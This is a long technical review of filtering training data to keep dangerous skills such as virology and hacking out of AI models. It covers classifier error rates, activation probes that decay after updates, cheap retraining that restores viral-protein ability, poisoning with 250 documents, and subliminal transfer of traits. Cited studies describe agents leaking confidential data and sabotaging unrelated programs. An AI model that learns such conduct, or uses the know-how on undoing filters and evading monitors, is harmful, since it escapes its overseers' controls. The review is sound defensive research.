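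Token filtering needs a classifier that uses context to classify each word, so that "virus" counts as medicine in one sentence and computing in another. Rathi and Radford used the internal features of a larger model to label examples, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on them. When they flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In larger models, a more aggressive threshold could make up for a poor classifier, though it somewhat reduced performance on everything else.

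Removal has a side benefit for narrow products. Models trained with it learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as unfiltered models, while still answering other questions normally. Document-filtered models learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary requests.

None of this has been tested on user conversations. Dropping individual tokens would probably be less straightforward in an update like Composer's than in pretraining, because the update rewards a whole answer.

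### One million interactions a day

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes: *recall*, the share of unwanted items it catches, and *precision*, the share of flagged items that are unwanted. Shilov and colleagues report 98% recall and 44% precision for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, which is a useful starting point for filtering a stream.

For example, if an assistant handles 1,000,000 interactions a day and 1% of them (10,000) fall in the excluded domain, a filter with 98% recall catches 9,800 and misses 200 a day, or 73,000 a year. If its precision is 44%, it flags about 22,300 interactions a day to catch those 9,800, and the system never learns from the other 12,500, which are useful.

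The first half of that calculation is sound if the recall is right. The second half has a problem, because precision depends on how common unwanted items are:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the *base rate*, the share of all items that are unwanted, r is the recall, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of useful items that the filter wrongly flags. When unwanted items are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes, because it applies to so many useful items.

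O'Brien and colleagues measured the 44% on a test set in which about 36% of the documents were unwanted. It is the figure for the keyword list alone, although Shilov and colleagues describe it as the classifier's. Solving the formula for the list's false-alarm rate gives about 69%. That rate is so high partly because about a third of the acceptable documents in the test set were web pages that the list had already flagged.

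On ordinary web text, the same list flagged only 8.4% of all documents. The table applies three possible false-alarm rates to the illustrative stream, each with a 1% base rate and 98% recall.

| Assumption | False-alarm rate | Useful items discarded per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision stays at 44% | 1.3% | 12,500 | 44% |
| List flags 8.4% of all items, as on web text | 7.5% | 74,400 | 12% |
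| Useful items are as hard as those in the test set | 69% | 685,000 | 1.4% |

The figure of 12,500 is therefore optimistic unless the field is far from the excluded domain. A list of virology terms would seldom flag programming questions, but a filter meant to keep attack techniques out of a coding assistant would flag them constantly, and most of the items it discarded would be security questions that programmers need answered.

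Precision can also change when the share of unwanted text changes, even if the filter stays the same. At the first row's false-alarm rate of 1.3%, precision would rise from 44% to about 80% if a news event pushed the unwanted share from 1% to 5%, and would fall to 7% if the share dropped to 0.1%. To tell whether the filter itself has got worse, an operator should track recall and the false-alarm rate, which means checking a sample of the items the filter lets through as well as those it flags.

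That check is laborious because leaks are rare. In the illustration, only about one admitted item in 4,900 is unwanted, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. The 98% may not apply to users' messages, because O'Brien and colleagues measured it largely on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and users ask about the same subjects in plainer words. Some unwanted content also looks harmless, so no filter would catch it.

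### How much a small leak teaches

If each leaked item contains 1,000 tokens, the illustrative stream admits 200,000 unwanted tokens a day. That is twice what Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo a document filter, but the system would take about four years to accumulate the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. In both experiments the unwanted text was concentrated, whereas in the stream it is scattered among millions of useful items. The amount needed to undo a real product's filter could fall anywhere between these two figures, or outside them.

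Marosi and Antal offer a way to estimate the effect of a leak on what the model can do. They trained chess models on only a fraction of the examples of getting out of check, and found that performance followed a simple rule:

odds with a leak = s × odds with all examples + (1 − s) × odds with none

The odds are the probability of choosing a legal reply divided by the probability of choosing one that leaves the king in check. Here s is the share of examples that get through the filter, so 98% recall gives an s of 0.02. The models compared are equally good at everything else.

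Early in training, a chess model given no examples of checks already had about 13% of the odds of a fully trained model, because it could learn a good deal about checks from the rest of the game. A 2% leak would raise that only slightly, to 15%. Later in training, the model with no examples had only 1.4% of the fully trained model's odds, and the same leak would raise that to 3.4%. As the model improves, the same leak therefore comes to account for more than half of its ability at the excluded skill.

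Leaks also reduce the training a model needs to recover a filtered skill. Small chess models that had seen 3% of the examples later regained the skill with a quarter as much training as models that had seen none. Shilov and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. The model's error on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories slipped past the filter.

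The chess rule held well for shares as low as 1%, and it also predicted how well a 7-billion-parameter model recalled capital cities. It fitted several other skills poorly, so it isn't reliable enough to certify a filter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open question whether larger models need filters with higher recall. They find that filtering has worked best for entire fields of science or engineering and less well for niche topics, and they are unsure about subjects such as computer security.

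### A classifier that reads the model it guards

The filters described so far are separate programs that stay the same while the model changes. Classifying text by the model's own *activations* takes less computation. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A simple classifier trained on them, called a *probe*, adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

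A narrow model can probably support such a filter. Rathi and Radford found that probes on their filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered ones, but the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A probe might therefore detect that a text is outside the model's domain but not how dangerous it is.

Each update changes the activations while the probe stays the same, so the probe can become inaccurate. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a failure of this kind in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's activations. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, started at 85–90%. After what they describe as a tiny shift in the activations, it fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Average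 confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so an operator watching confidence might not have noticed the failure.

But Sahoo and colleagues never updated a model. They simulated updates by altering the activations of the test comments directly, with random noise, a shift in one fixed direction, or a rotation. The paper equates a noise setting of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree. By its own formula, though, the noise applies separately to each of 896 numbers, so its overall size is:

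0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The original set of activations has a length of 1, so the noise is 60% as large as the signal and turns the activations by about 31 degrees. The fixed-direction result is also puzzling because adding the same shift to every comment moves all the scores by nearly the same amount, which should leave their ranking, and so the AUROC, almost unchanged. According to an appendix, the simulated drift may not resemble real updates.

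Results from real updates are more mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests and found that fixed probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC. That is a serious loss for a filter, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a much larger one, with probes decaying to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training.

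In other studies, probes still worked after much larger changes to the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base models and their fully trained versions. The probes lost little accuracy on activations taken from the text itself, but transferred less well at the point where the model forms its answer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes still worked on distilled successors of a base model. A filter that screens incoming text may therefore be safer than one that reads the model's activations as it prepares to reply, but results vary too much to assume that any given update is harmless.

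An operator can repair a probe after each update. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* did this by passing the same texts through the original and updated models and fitting a simple mathematical map between the two sets of activations. This restored the probes in all nine cases and needed no new labels. Alternatively, the operator can keep a frozen copy of the original model just for filtering. Its activations never shift, but the operator then has to run every interaction through a second model.

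## Filtering a specialized protein model, then training it further

Protein data is easier to filter than web text because biologists have already labeled most known proteins by the organism they come from. A developer can use these labels to remove viral proteins, without relying on a classifier's guesses. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues used the labels to test filtering on models that are specialized from the start. They trained protein models with and without viral proteins, then measured how much further training would restore the missing ability.

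### Leaving out the viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats the chain as text. During training, a program hides about 15% of the amino acids in each chain, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Developers usually release the weights of such models, so anyone can train them further.

Maiwald and colleagues copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Besides the full training data, they prepared four filtered versions, each leaving out everything the narrower ones left out:

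- proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of entries);
- proteins from viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants (0.26%);
- all viral proteins (0.88%);
- all viral proteins and any others that closely resemble them (4.8%).

The comparison used three tasks. The first was the training task itself, measured by the loss on proteins the models had not seen. The second was predicting how mutations affect a protein, scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the model ordered the mutations exactly right, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one. In the third, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

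### A deficit that grows with the model

The table compares models trained without any viral proteins to unfiltered models of the same size, on viral proteins only.

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in rank correlation for mutations | Change in precision for contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
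| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

The mutation results for the three smallest models could be due to chance, and each model was trained only once, but all three tasks show the same trend. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any size, and it slightly improved contact prediction in the two largest models.

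Even the largest deficit is moderate. A loss increase of 0.173 means the model gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower, on average. The unfiltered models weren't very good at viral proteins either, since ESM-2 is weaker on them than some other protein models. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

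The deficit grows because unfiltered models improve faster with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The filtered model still got better at viral proteins by training on other proteins. Longer training also helped. In the last third of training, the 650-million-parameter model with the widest filter reduced its loss on viral proteins by 0.010, compared with 0.037 for the unfiltered model. Even with a perfect filter, a protein model that keeps learning from permitted data would probably keep improving slowly in the excluded domain.

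The averages also hide large differences between viruses. Among viral families with enough test proteins to compare, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. They were also the only family with a clear loss on mutations. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. An operator who tracks one average for an excluded domain could easily miss parts of it where the filter has almost no effect.

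Wider filters worked better, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, compared with 0.102 for the narrowest. The narrower filters mostly harmed performance on the families they removed, which suggests that a model learns a viral family mainly from that family's own proteins.

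### What it costs to undo

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed. At every model size, the filtered models' average performance caught up with that of the unfiltered models.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, recovering the loss on viral proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, or $47–79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during retraining. The original training would have cost roughly $20,000 under the same assumptions, so undoing the filter cost less than 0.5% of that. Skill at predicting mutations returned sooner, for about $16–23.

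These prices don't include finding and preparing the data, but that makes little difference for proteins, since most are in public databases.

Recovery cost rose with model size, from under $2 at 150 million parameters to about $14–15 at 650 million. Larger models learned more from each step of retraining, but they also had more to regain. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover. Part of the difference arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

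That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of tokens needed to undo Glarou and Jaggi's document filter also fell slightly in absolute terms, from 130,000 in their smallest model to 100,000 in their largest. But filtering had raised the loss on medical papers by about the same amount in their two largest models (0.23 and 0.21), while in the protein models the deficit kept growing with model size. Whether a bigger model is harder to restore probably depends on how much filtering weakened it.

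At 650 million parameters, retraining until viral performance recovered also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011–0.026. This increase was larger than the change caused by filtering, but far smaller than the 0.36–0.44 that the model regained on the viral proteins most affected by the filter. The model began to forget other proteins because the retraining data was entirely viral. In a stream made up mostly of in-field data, continued training on that data would probably prevent this forgetting, so an operator could not rely on it as a warning sign.

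The recovered ability was not superficial. After Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models the same further training on laboratory measurements, their average scores on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other. Before that training, recovery had been uneven, and the recovered model still scored well below the unfiltered one on a few individual tests.

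The amount of training needed to restore a capability can also be a misleading measure of what a model has already learned. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had been trained on the unwanted biology, and rewrote some of its parameters without changing its outputs. This required no training or data, yet the model then learned more slowly in further training than the strongly filtered one. Slow recovery may therefore mean only that a model is slow to train, so an operator also needs to test what the model can do now.

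### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

DETER, the method by Glarou and Jaggi that adds gradient ascent to pretraining, tries to raise recovery cost directly. In simplified form, it alternates two kinds of step:

ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss on permitted text

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

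Here η is the step size and c is the strength of suppression. The plus sign in the second line makes the step raise the loss instead of lowering it. DETER takes one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, which adds only about 2% to the computation. Its filter removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training tokens, and the suppression steps use the most medical quarter of the removed material.

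Training programs also keep a running record of past gradients to smooth each step. DETER keeps a separate record for suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared one record in a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 with separate records. Sharing a record also did extra damage to performance on medicine, but almost all of that damage disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

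The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Relearning took 3 times as many tokens as with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at about 1 billion. The next table shows what the largest models lost in exchange. Its middle columns give the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model. For the questions, this is the loss on the text of the correct answer.

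| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to relearn, relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 1 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 2.2 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 20.4 |

DETER reduced performance on medicine far more than document filtering did, with fairly small additional losses in biology and general knowledge. It also harmed biology less than token filtering did. But the models had at most about a billion parameters, and each was pretrained only once.

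The timing of the ascent steps seems essential. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, relearning took only 6% more tokens than after filtering alone. When they spread the steps through pretraining, it took 13.5 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. They suggest that the ordinary steps keep repairing useful predictions while the ascent steps work against the medical ones, but haven't tested this.

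An operator could also add suppression steps to every update after release. Nobody has tested this, but suppression that began 60% of the way through pretraining made relearning slightly harder than suppression from the start did, although it harmed the model's biology performance more. The method may therefore work on a model that is already partly trained.

The 20-fold figure refers only to predicting the text of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions at the point when their predictions of papers had recovered. The 521-million-parameter filtered model was no better at the questions than before retraining. Its loss had been 1.37 above the unfiltered model's at the start and was now 1.54 above it. It had apparently relearned the style of medical papers but little of the medicine. The DETER model had improved on the questions, but its loss was still 2.32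 above the unfiltered model's. With longer retraining, DETER's advantage over token filtering on these questions disappeared.

### Concentrated and diluted relearning

Both studies retrained their models on concentrated data, whereas the deployment stream in the earlier illustration contained 200,000 unwanted tokens a day, or about one item in 4,900. If a model learned as much from each of those tokens as from a token in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, it would regain its ability to predict medical papers in about ten days, even after DETER. But it may learn much less from unwanted tokens when they are this diluted.

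One reason is that models forget between exposures. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented people and events into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the correct facts rose sharply, then gradually fell over the following steps. These gains accumulate when a fact recurs often enough, but Chang and colleagues suggest that the model never learns a fact if the gap between exposures is too long. Forgetting was also faster when each training step used less data. Small, frequent updates might therefore retain less from occasional exposures than pretraining would.

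Rare material also competes for a model's limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above a certain share, it began to memorize them quickly. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model reduces its total error more by using its capacity for common patterns than for rare facts.

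Researchers who measure recovery also want to know how fast it can happen, so Glarou and Jaggi used the step size that restored medical ability with the fewest tokens. An operator chooses step sizes to improve the product, and those may teach the excluded domain much less efficiently.

There are also good reasons to expect a trickle of text to accumulate. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls as models grow, and in their experiments a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The threshold also applies to each fact separately. When they discarded half the biographies but kept the same total share of biography text, a 410-million-parameter model went from memorizing almost nothing to memorizing 37% of all the facts. Users who keep asking about the same few topics could have a similar effect, because a small amount of text would then repeat the same few facts.

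For some kinds of learning, the relevant documents' share of the training data hardly matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Planting one behaviour is much easier than teaching a subject, so this is only a loose analogy.

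The Rust experiment by Marosi and Antal is a better comparison. The filtered model regained half of its lost accuracy from text that was only 0.2% Rust. Programming languages share a lot of structure, so the model already had most of what it needed. Biographies of invented people are different because nothing else in the data helps a model guess someone's birthday. A real excluded domain contains both kinds of knowledge. A trickle of leaked text would probably restore the domain's vocabulary and common patterns first, because they recur in almost every item, and rare facts much later or never.

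In one test, Maiwald and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter and trained it further on either 122 sets of non-viral laboratory measurements of mutations or the same sets plus 13 viral ones. They then tested it on viral proteins outside the training data. Non-viral measurements alone closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, and the mixture closed 82%. On a second benchmark, which contained no proteins closely related to the viral ones in the training data, the figures were 33% and 51%.

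The filtered model improved mainly because it became better at judging mutations in general, not viral ones in particular. The unfiltered model also improved when it received the same training, so the gap between the two shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091 after training without viral data, and to 0.063 after training with it. The absolute improvement still matters for misuse. Almost 10% of the measurement sets in the mixture were viral, so the test is weaker evidence about the effect of small amounts of viral data.

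### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would hold the amount of excluded material constant and vary how thinly it is spread. Medicine would be a harmless topic to test. A researcher could take Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model and continue training it on medical text alone, or on general and biology text with medical text making up 1%, 0.1% or one part in 4,900 of the data. Each run would include the same total number of medical tokens.

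This would be feasible. At a dilution of one medical token per 4,900 tokens of other text, the 100,000 medical tokens that undid the document filter would be spread through 490 million tokens, or about 2.4% of the amount used in pretraining. Testing DETER at the same dilution would take about 10 billion tokens, or half the amount used in pretraining. The runs should continue well past these points, since a model's predictions of medical papers recover long before its answers to medical questions do.

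The experiment needs two comparison runs. One uses no medical text, to measure how much medicine the model learns from the permitted data alone. The other trains an unfiltered model on the same streams, to separate regained medical knowledge from general improvement. It would also help to compare medical text that arrives evenly with text that arrives in bursts, and a few repeated facts with many different ones. At regular intervals, the researcher would test the model on medical papers and questions, then retrain a copy on concentrated medical text to see whether it now needed less training to recover medical knowledge.

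If the runs reach the same level of medical ability after the same number of medical tokens, dilution gives no protection, and an operator should limit the total amount of medical text that leaks through over the system's lifetime. If the model learns no medicine when the share of medical text is below a certain level, the operator should limit the share, and lower that limit whenever the model gets bigger. If the run without medical text recovers almost as much ability as the others, a better filter would make little difference, and the operator would need a control that acts on the model itself.

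## What a content filter cannot see

Even if a filter removed every item about the excluded domain from an update stream, the model could still learn something about that domain by combining clues from many permitted items, none of which reveals much by itself. Training on items written by another AI model can also pass on that model's habits, even when the text is unrelated to them. A filter that checks one item at a time would miss both effects.

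### Working out Paris from distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether a language model can combine clues scattered through its training data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI chat models on short exchanges about real cities under made-up names. In one exchange, the user asks for the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney, and the answer is 16,900 km. City 50337 is Paris, but no exchange mentions this. The researchers hid São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos in the same data.

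One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules out one of them. Treutlein and colleagues made the problem harder by adding random errors to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one.

Each hidden city appeared in about 5,000 exchanges. After training, GPT-3.5 could predict distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. It also correctly identified City 50337, its country and what people ate there more often than it would have by guessing. Its prompt contained none of the training exchanges, and it answered without writing out any reasoning first.

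The other four tasks had the same form:

| Task | Training data | What the model had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a hidden city | Which city it is |
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | How biased each coin is |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6 | The rule (here, divide by 3 and round down) |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from a random mix of two rules, with no names attached | Both rules |
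| Parity learning | Parities of small groups of hidden bits | The value of each bit |

The models did better than guessing on all five tasks, but not reliably. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models did poorly on complex structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Both models are several generations old, so current ones may well be better at this. The paper left open whether the ability extends to more complicated facts.

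Reading the data is a poor way to find out what a model would learn from it. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, the model did worse on every task and essentially failed on three. An operator who asked a language model to check a batch of updates for hidden implications might find none, even if a model trained on the batch would learn them. The experiment didn't let the model reason in writing, which would probably help.

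The Paris result is less alarming for a narrow model, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and the training only taught it that a new label referred to the city. A model that had never read about Paris could at best have worked out the city's coordinates. The coin and function results are closer to new knowledge, but those answers were also simple combinations of ideas the model already had.

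Inference across documents should therefore matter most when the excluded knowledge is close to the retained domain. For example, a coding assistant trained on thousands of bug fixes for one program could in principle work out which of the program's weaknesses an attacker should try, even if no bug report mentions an attack. The clues in a real stream would also be much sparser than in the experiment, where each hidden city took up a fifth of the training data. To catch this kind of learning, an operator has to test the updated model with questions about the excluded knowledge.

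### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't refer to it. They called this *subliminal learning*, and the work later appeared in *Nature*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any output that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

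Computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems also carried preferences. Teacher models that the researchers had trained to misbehave in many ways passed on that misbehavior through number sequences, even after a filter removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later research on how subliminal learning works. If teachers with different favourite animals write the same kind of data, always choosing the most probable next token, their outputs are almost identical and differ only at scattered tokens, called *divergence tokens*. If the student doesn't train on those tokens, most of the effect disappears.

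A plausible explanation is that the teacher's love of owls slightly shifts its internal activity, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely numbers it picks. The student learns to make the same choices, and other studies that Weckbecker and colleagues cite found that its internal activity shifts in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. That shift corresponds to the same preference in a copy of the same model but might not correspond to anything in particular in a model with different internals, which would explain why the effect mostly appears when teacher and student share a base model.

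Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a preference when their meaning is fixed in advance. They told a teacher model with a stated preference for one animal to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They had a second model score each paraphrase and discarded any that strayed from the original meaning or contained words related to the animal. They then trained a student model for ten passes over 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

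The dolphin teacher raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and the eagle teacher raised its student's preference for eagles by 11.1. The preferences for elephants and wolves each rose by less than three points. The preference for owls showed no statistically significant gain, although it had transferred successfully through numbers.

The researchers also had the dolphin teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, while the preference of a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults hardly changed. A content filter that removes text promoting dolphins would have no reason to remove these insults.

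### How dependable the effect is

Besides the failure with owls, other studies have found the effect weakened or absent. Weckbecker and colleagues tried to pass on a liking for cats and a liking for elephants in OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither transferred. Gisler and colleagues cite a study in which just rewording the student's prompts, so that they no longer matched the teacher's, weakened the effect.

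The student may also end up with a different preference from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite cities, animals or colours. They then trained students on the teachers' output and measured the change in each student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

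The teacher's answer came first among 30 candidates in nearly 25% of tests, compared with about 3% if the data carried no signal. In over half of the tests, an answer from the same group, such as the same family of colours, ranked above it. The signal is therefore real but imprecise, and an operator who tests the student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a closely related one.

### Tracing a trait back to its data

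Since the text looks harmless, a filter could instead look for the examples that push the model towards the unwanted behaviour. This is called *data attribution*. The simplest score that Weckbecker and colleagues tested compares two gradients:

score = cos(gradient of the loss on a training example, gradient of the loss on the answer "dog")

The cosine is close to 1 when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. A training step on the example would then also make the model more likely to answer "dog". A more elaborate method, EK-FAC, also accounts for the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters.

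On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with dogs as the target, training on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest produced as strong a preference as training on all of them. EK-FAC did much worse with elephants on the same model. Scoring whole sequences instead of single tokens was even less reliable, and on OLMo no method could be distinguished from chance for any target except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

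Masking divergence tokens usually worked better, but finding them requires extra teachers with different preferences. Attribution requires the operator to know in advance which behaviour to look for, and in the experiments the attribution scores came from a model that had already acquired that behaviour.

For an excluded domain, the operator does know the target. The operator could use virology exam questions in place of "dog", and the scores might then identify permitted documents that together teach virology, including clues like those about City 50337. Weckbecker and colleagues didn't test this. Because their results on animals were uneven, such scores seem better suited to choosing documents for closer inspection than to filtering them.

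### Records with the harmful steps removed

Companies increasingly train AI agents on records of other agents at work. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested what happens when a filter removes the bad behaviour from such records. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records, each a series of tool calls and results, and some of the steps were harmful. In one record, an agent meant to analyse students' work slows down an unrelated program on the same computer. Gemini then deleted the harmful steps to make a clean version.

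Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several datasets and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario designed by Anthropic.

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Records written as harmless by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Records written as harmless by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
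| Harmful records, unfiltered | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps had almost no effect. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread through the whole record, so removing individual actions leaves it in place.

Gemini's harmless records account for more than half of the total increase in the table, which suggests that much of the problem came from training on this kind of data, even without hidden intent. Hidden intent could explain only the remaining nine points or so, and even those might have another cause, since records with steps cut out may have gaps that records written from scratch don't. Training on the harmless records with random steps deleted would show whether such gaps matter.

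The leaking rate also comes from a single scenario, and all the models scored 0% on separate tests for scheming. Still, Gemini and Llama have different base models, so not every effect of this kind seems to require a shared base. Dixit cites 2026 work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model passed its traits to models from other families. Neither filtering the data by meaning nor paraphrasing the whole dataset stopped this.

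### Systems that learn from their own output

The traits that spread in these experiments, such as a favourite animal or a readiness to leak secrets, are not bodies of knowledge. The student in the owl experiment already knew what an owl was. None of the experiments shows a model learning virology from number sequences, so they are not evidence that facts spread in the same way.

One finding suggests that distillation can pass on facts too. Zhao and Zhong cite Behrens and Zdeborová (2026), who found that a student can gain information about examples that the teacher memorized and the student never saw. A teacher's output probabilities contain far more information than its finished text. An operator who distils a broad model into a narrow one should therefore test the student for excluded knowledge, even if every prompt was within the field.

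Traits matter for a continually learning system because subliminal learning works best when the model that writes the training data and the model that learns from it are nearly identical, as they often are in such a system. Composer's updates, for example, use interactions with the current checkpoint. But the subliminal learning experiments trained student models to imitate text, whereas Composer's loop uses reinforcement learning. Dixit does not claim that the results carry over to that loop.

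For a narrow system, the most troublesome trait would probably be a tendency to attempt questions outside its field. Suppose one version of a coding assistant stops declining medical questions. Training the next version on ordinary coding sessions from that assistant might pass the change on, and a medical filter would find nothing to remove. The new version would have no more medical knowledge than before, but users could more easily get at what it had.

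Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each item and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. In a loop like Composer's, this means testing each checkpoint before its output becomes training data. The same precaution applies to data from another model built on the same base, even if that model serves a different product.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model can also develop an excluded skill by practicing permitted ones. Hacking is an obvious candidate because it is largely a kind of programming. In October 2026, Moonshot, which made the base model for Composer 2, released a model that gives some idea of how much a filter can do in that situation.

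Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. As this training grew, so did the model's ability to exploit software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the "mid-training" data, which is used between pretraining and the final stages. Moonshot removed the security data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

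*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing a freely downloadable model that advanced the frontier of hacking ability. The company wasn't trying to make the model ignorant of security.

Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

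The extra training would have added about 57 points, and removing the security data prevented only a sixth of that gain. This somewhat understates the effect of the removal, because scores have little room to move near the top of the scale. The released model fails 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. In logits, the removal prevented about 27% of the gain, so most of the gain remained by either measure.

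General coding skill is the natural explanation for what remained. To build an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run it, work out why an attempt failed and try again. It practises all of these in ordinary debugging too. Small improvements in reliability compound over a long task. If an exploit took 20 steps and the model had to get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99% would raise its overall success rate from 36% to 82%.

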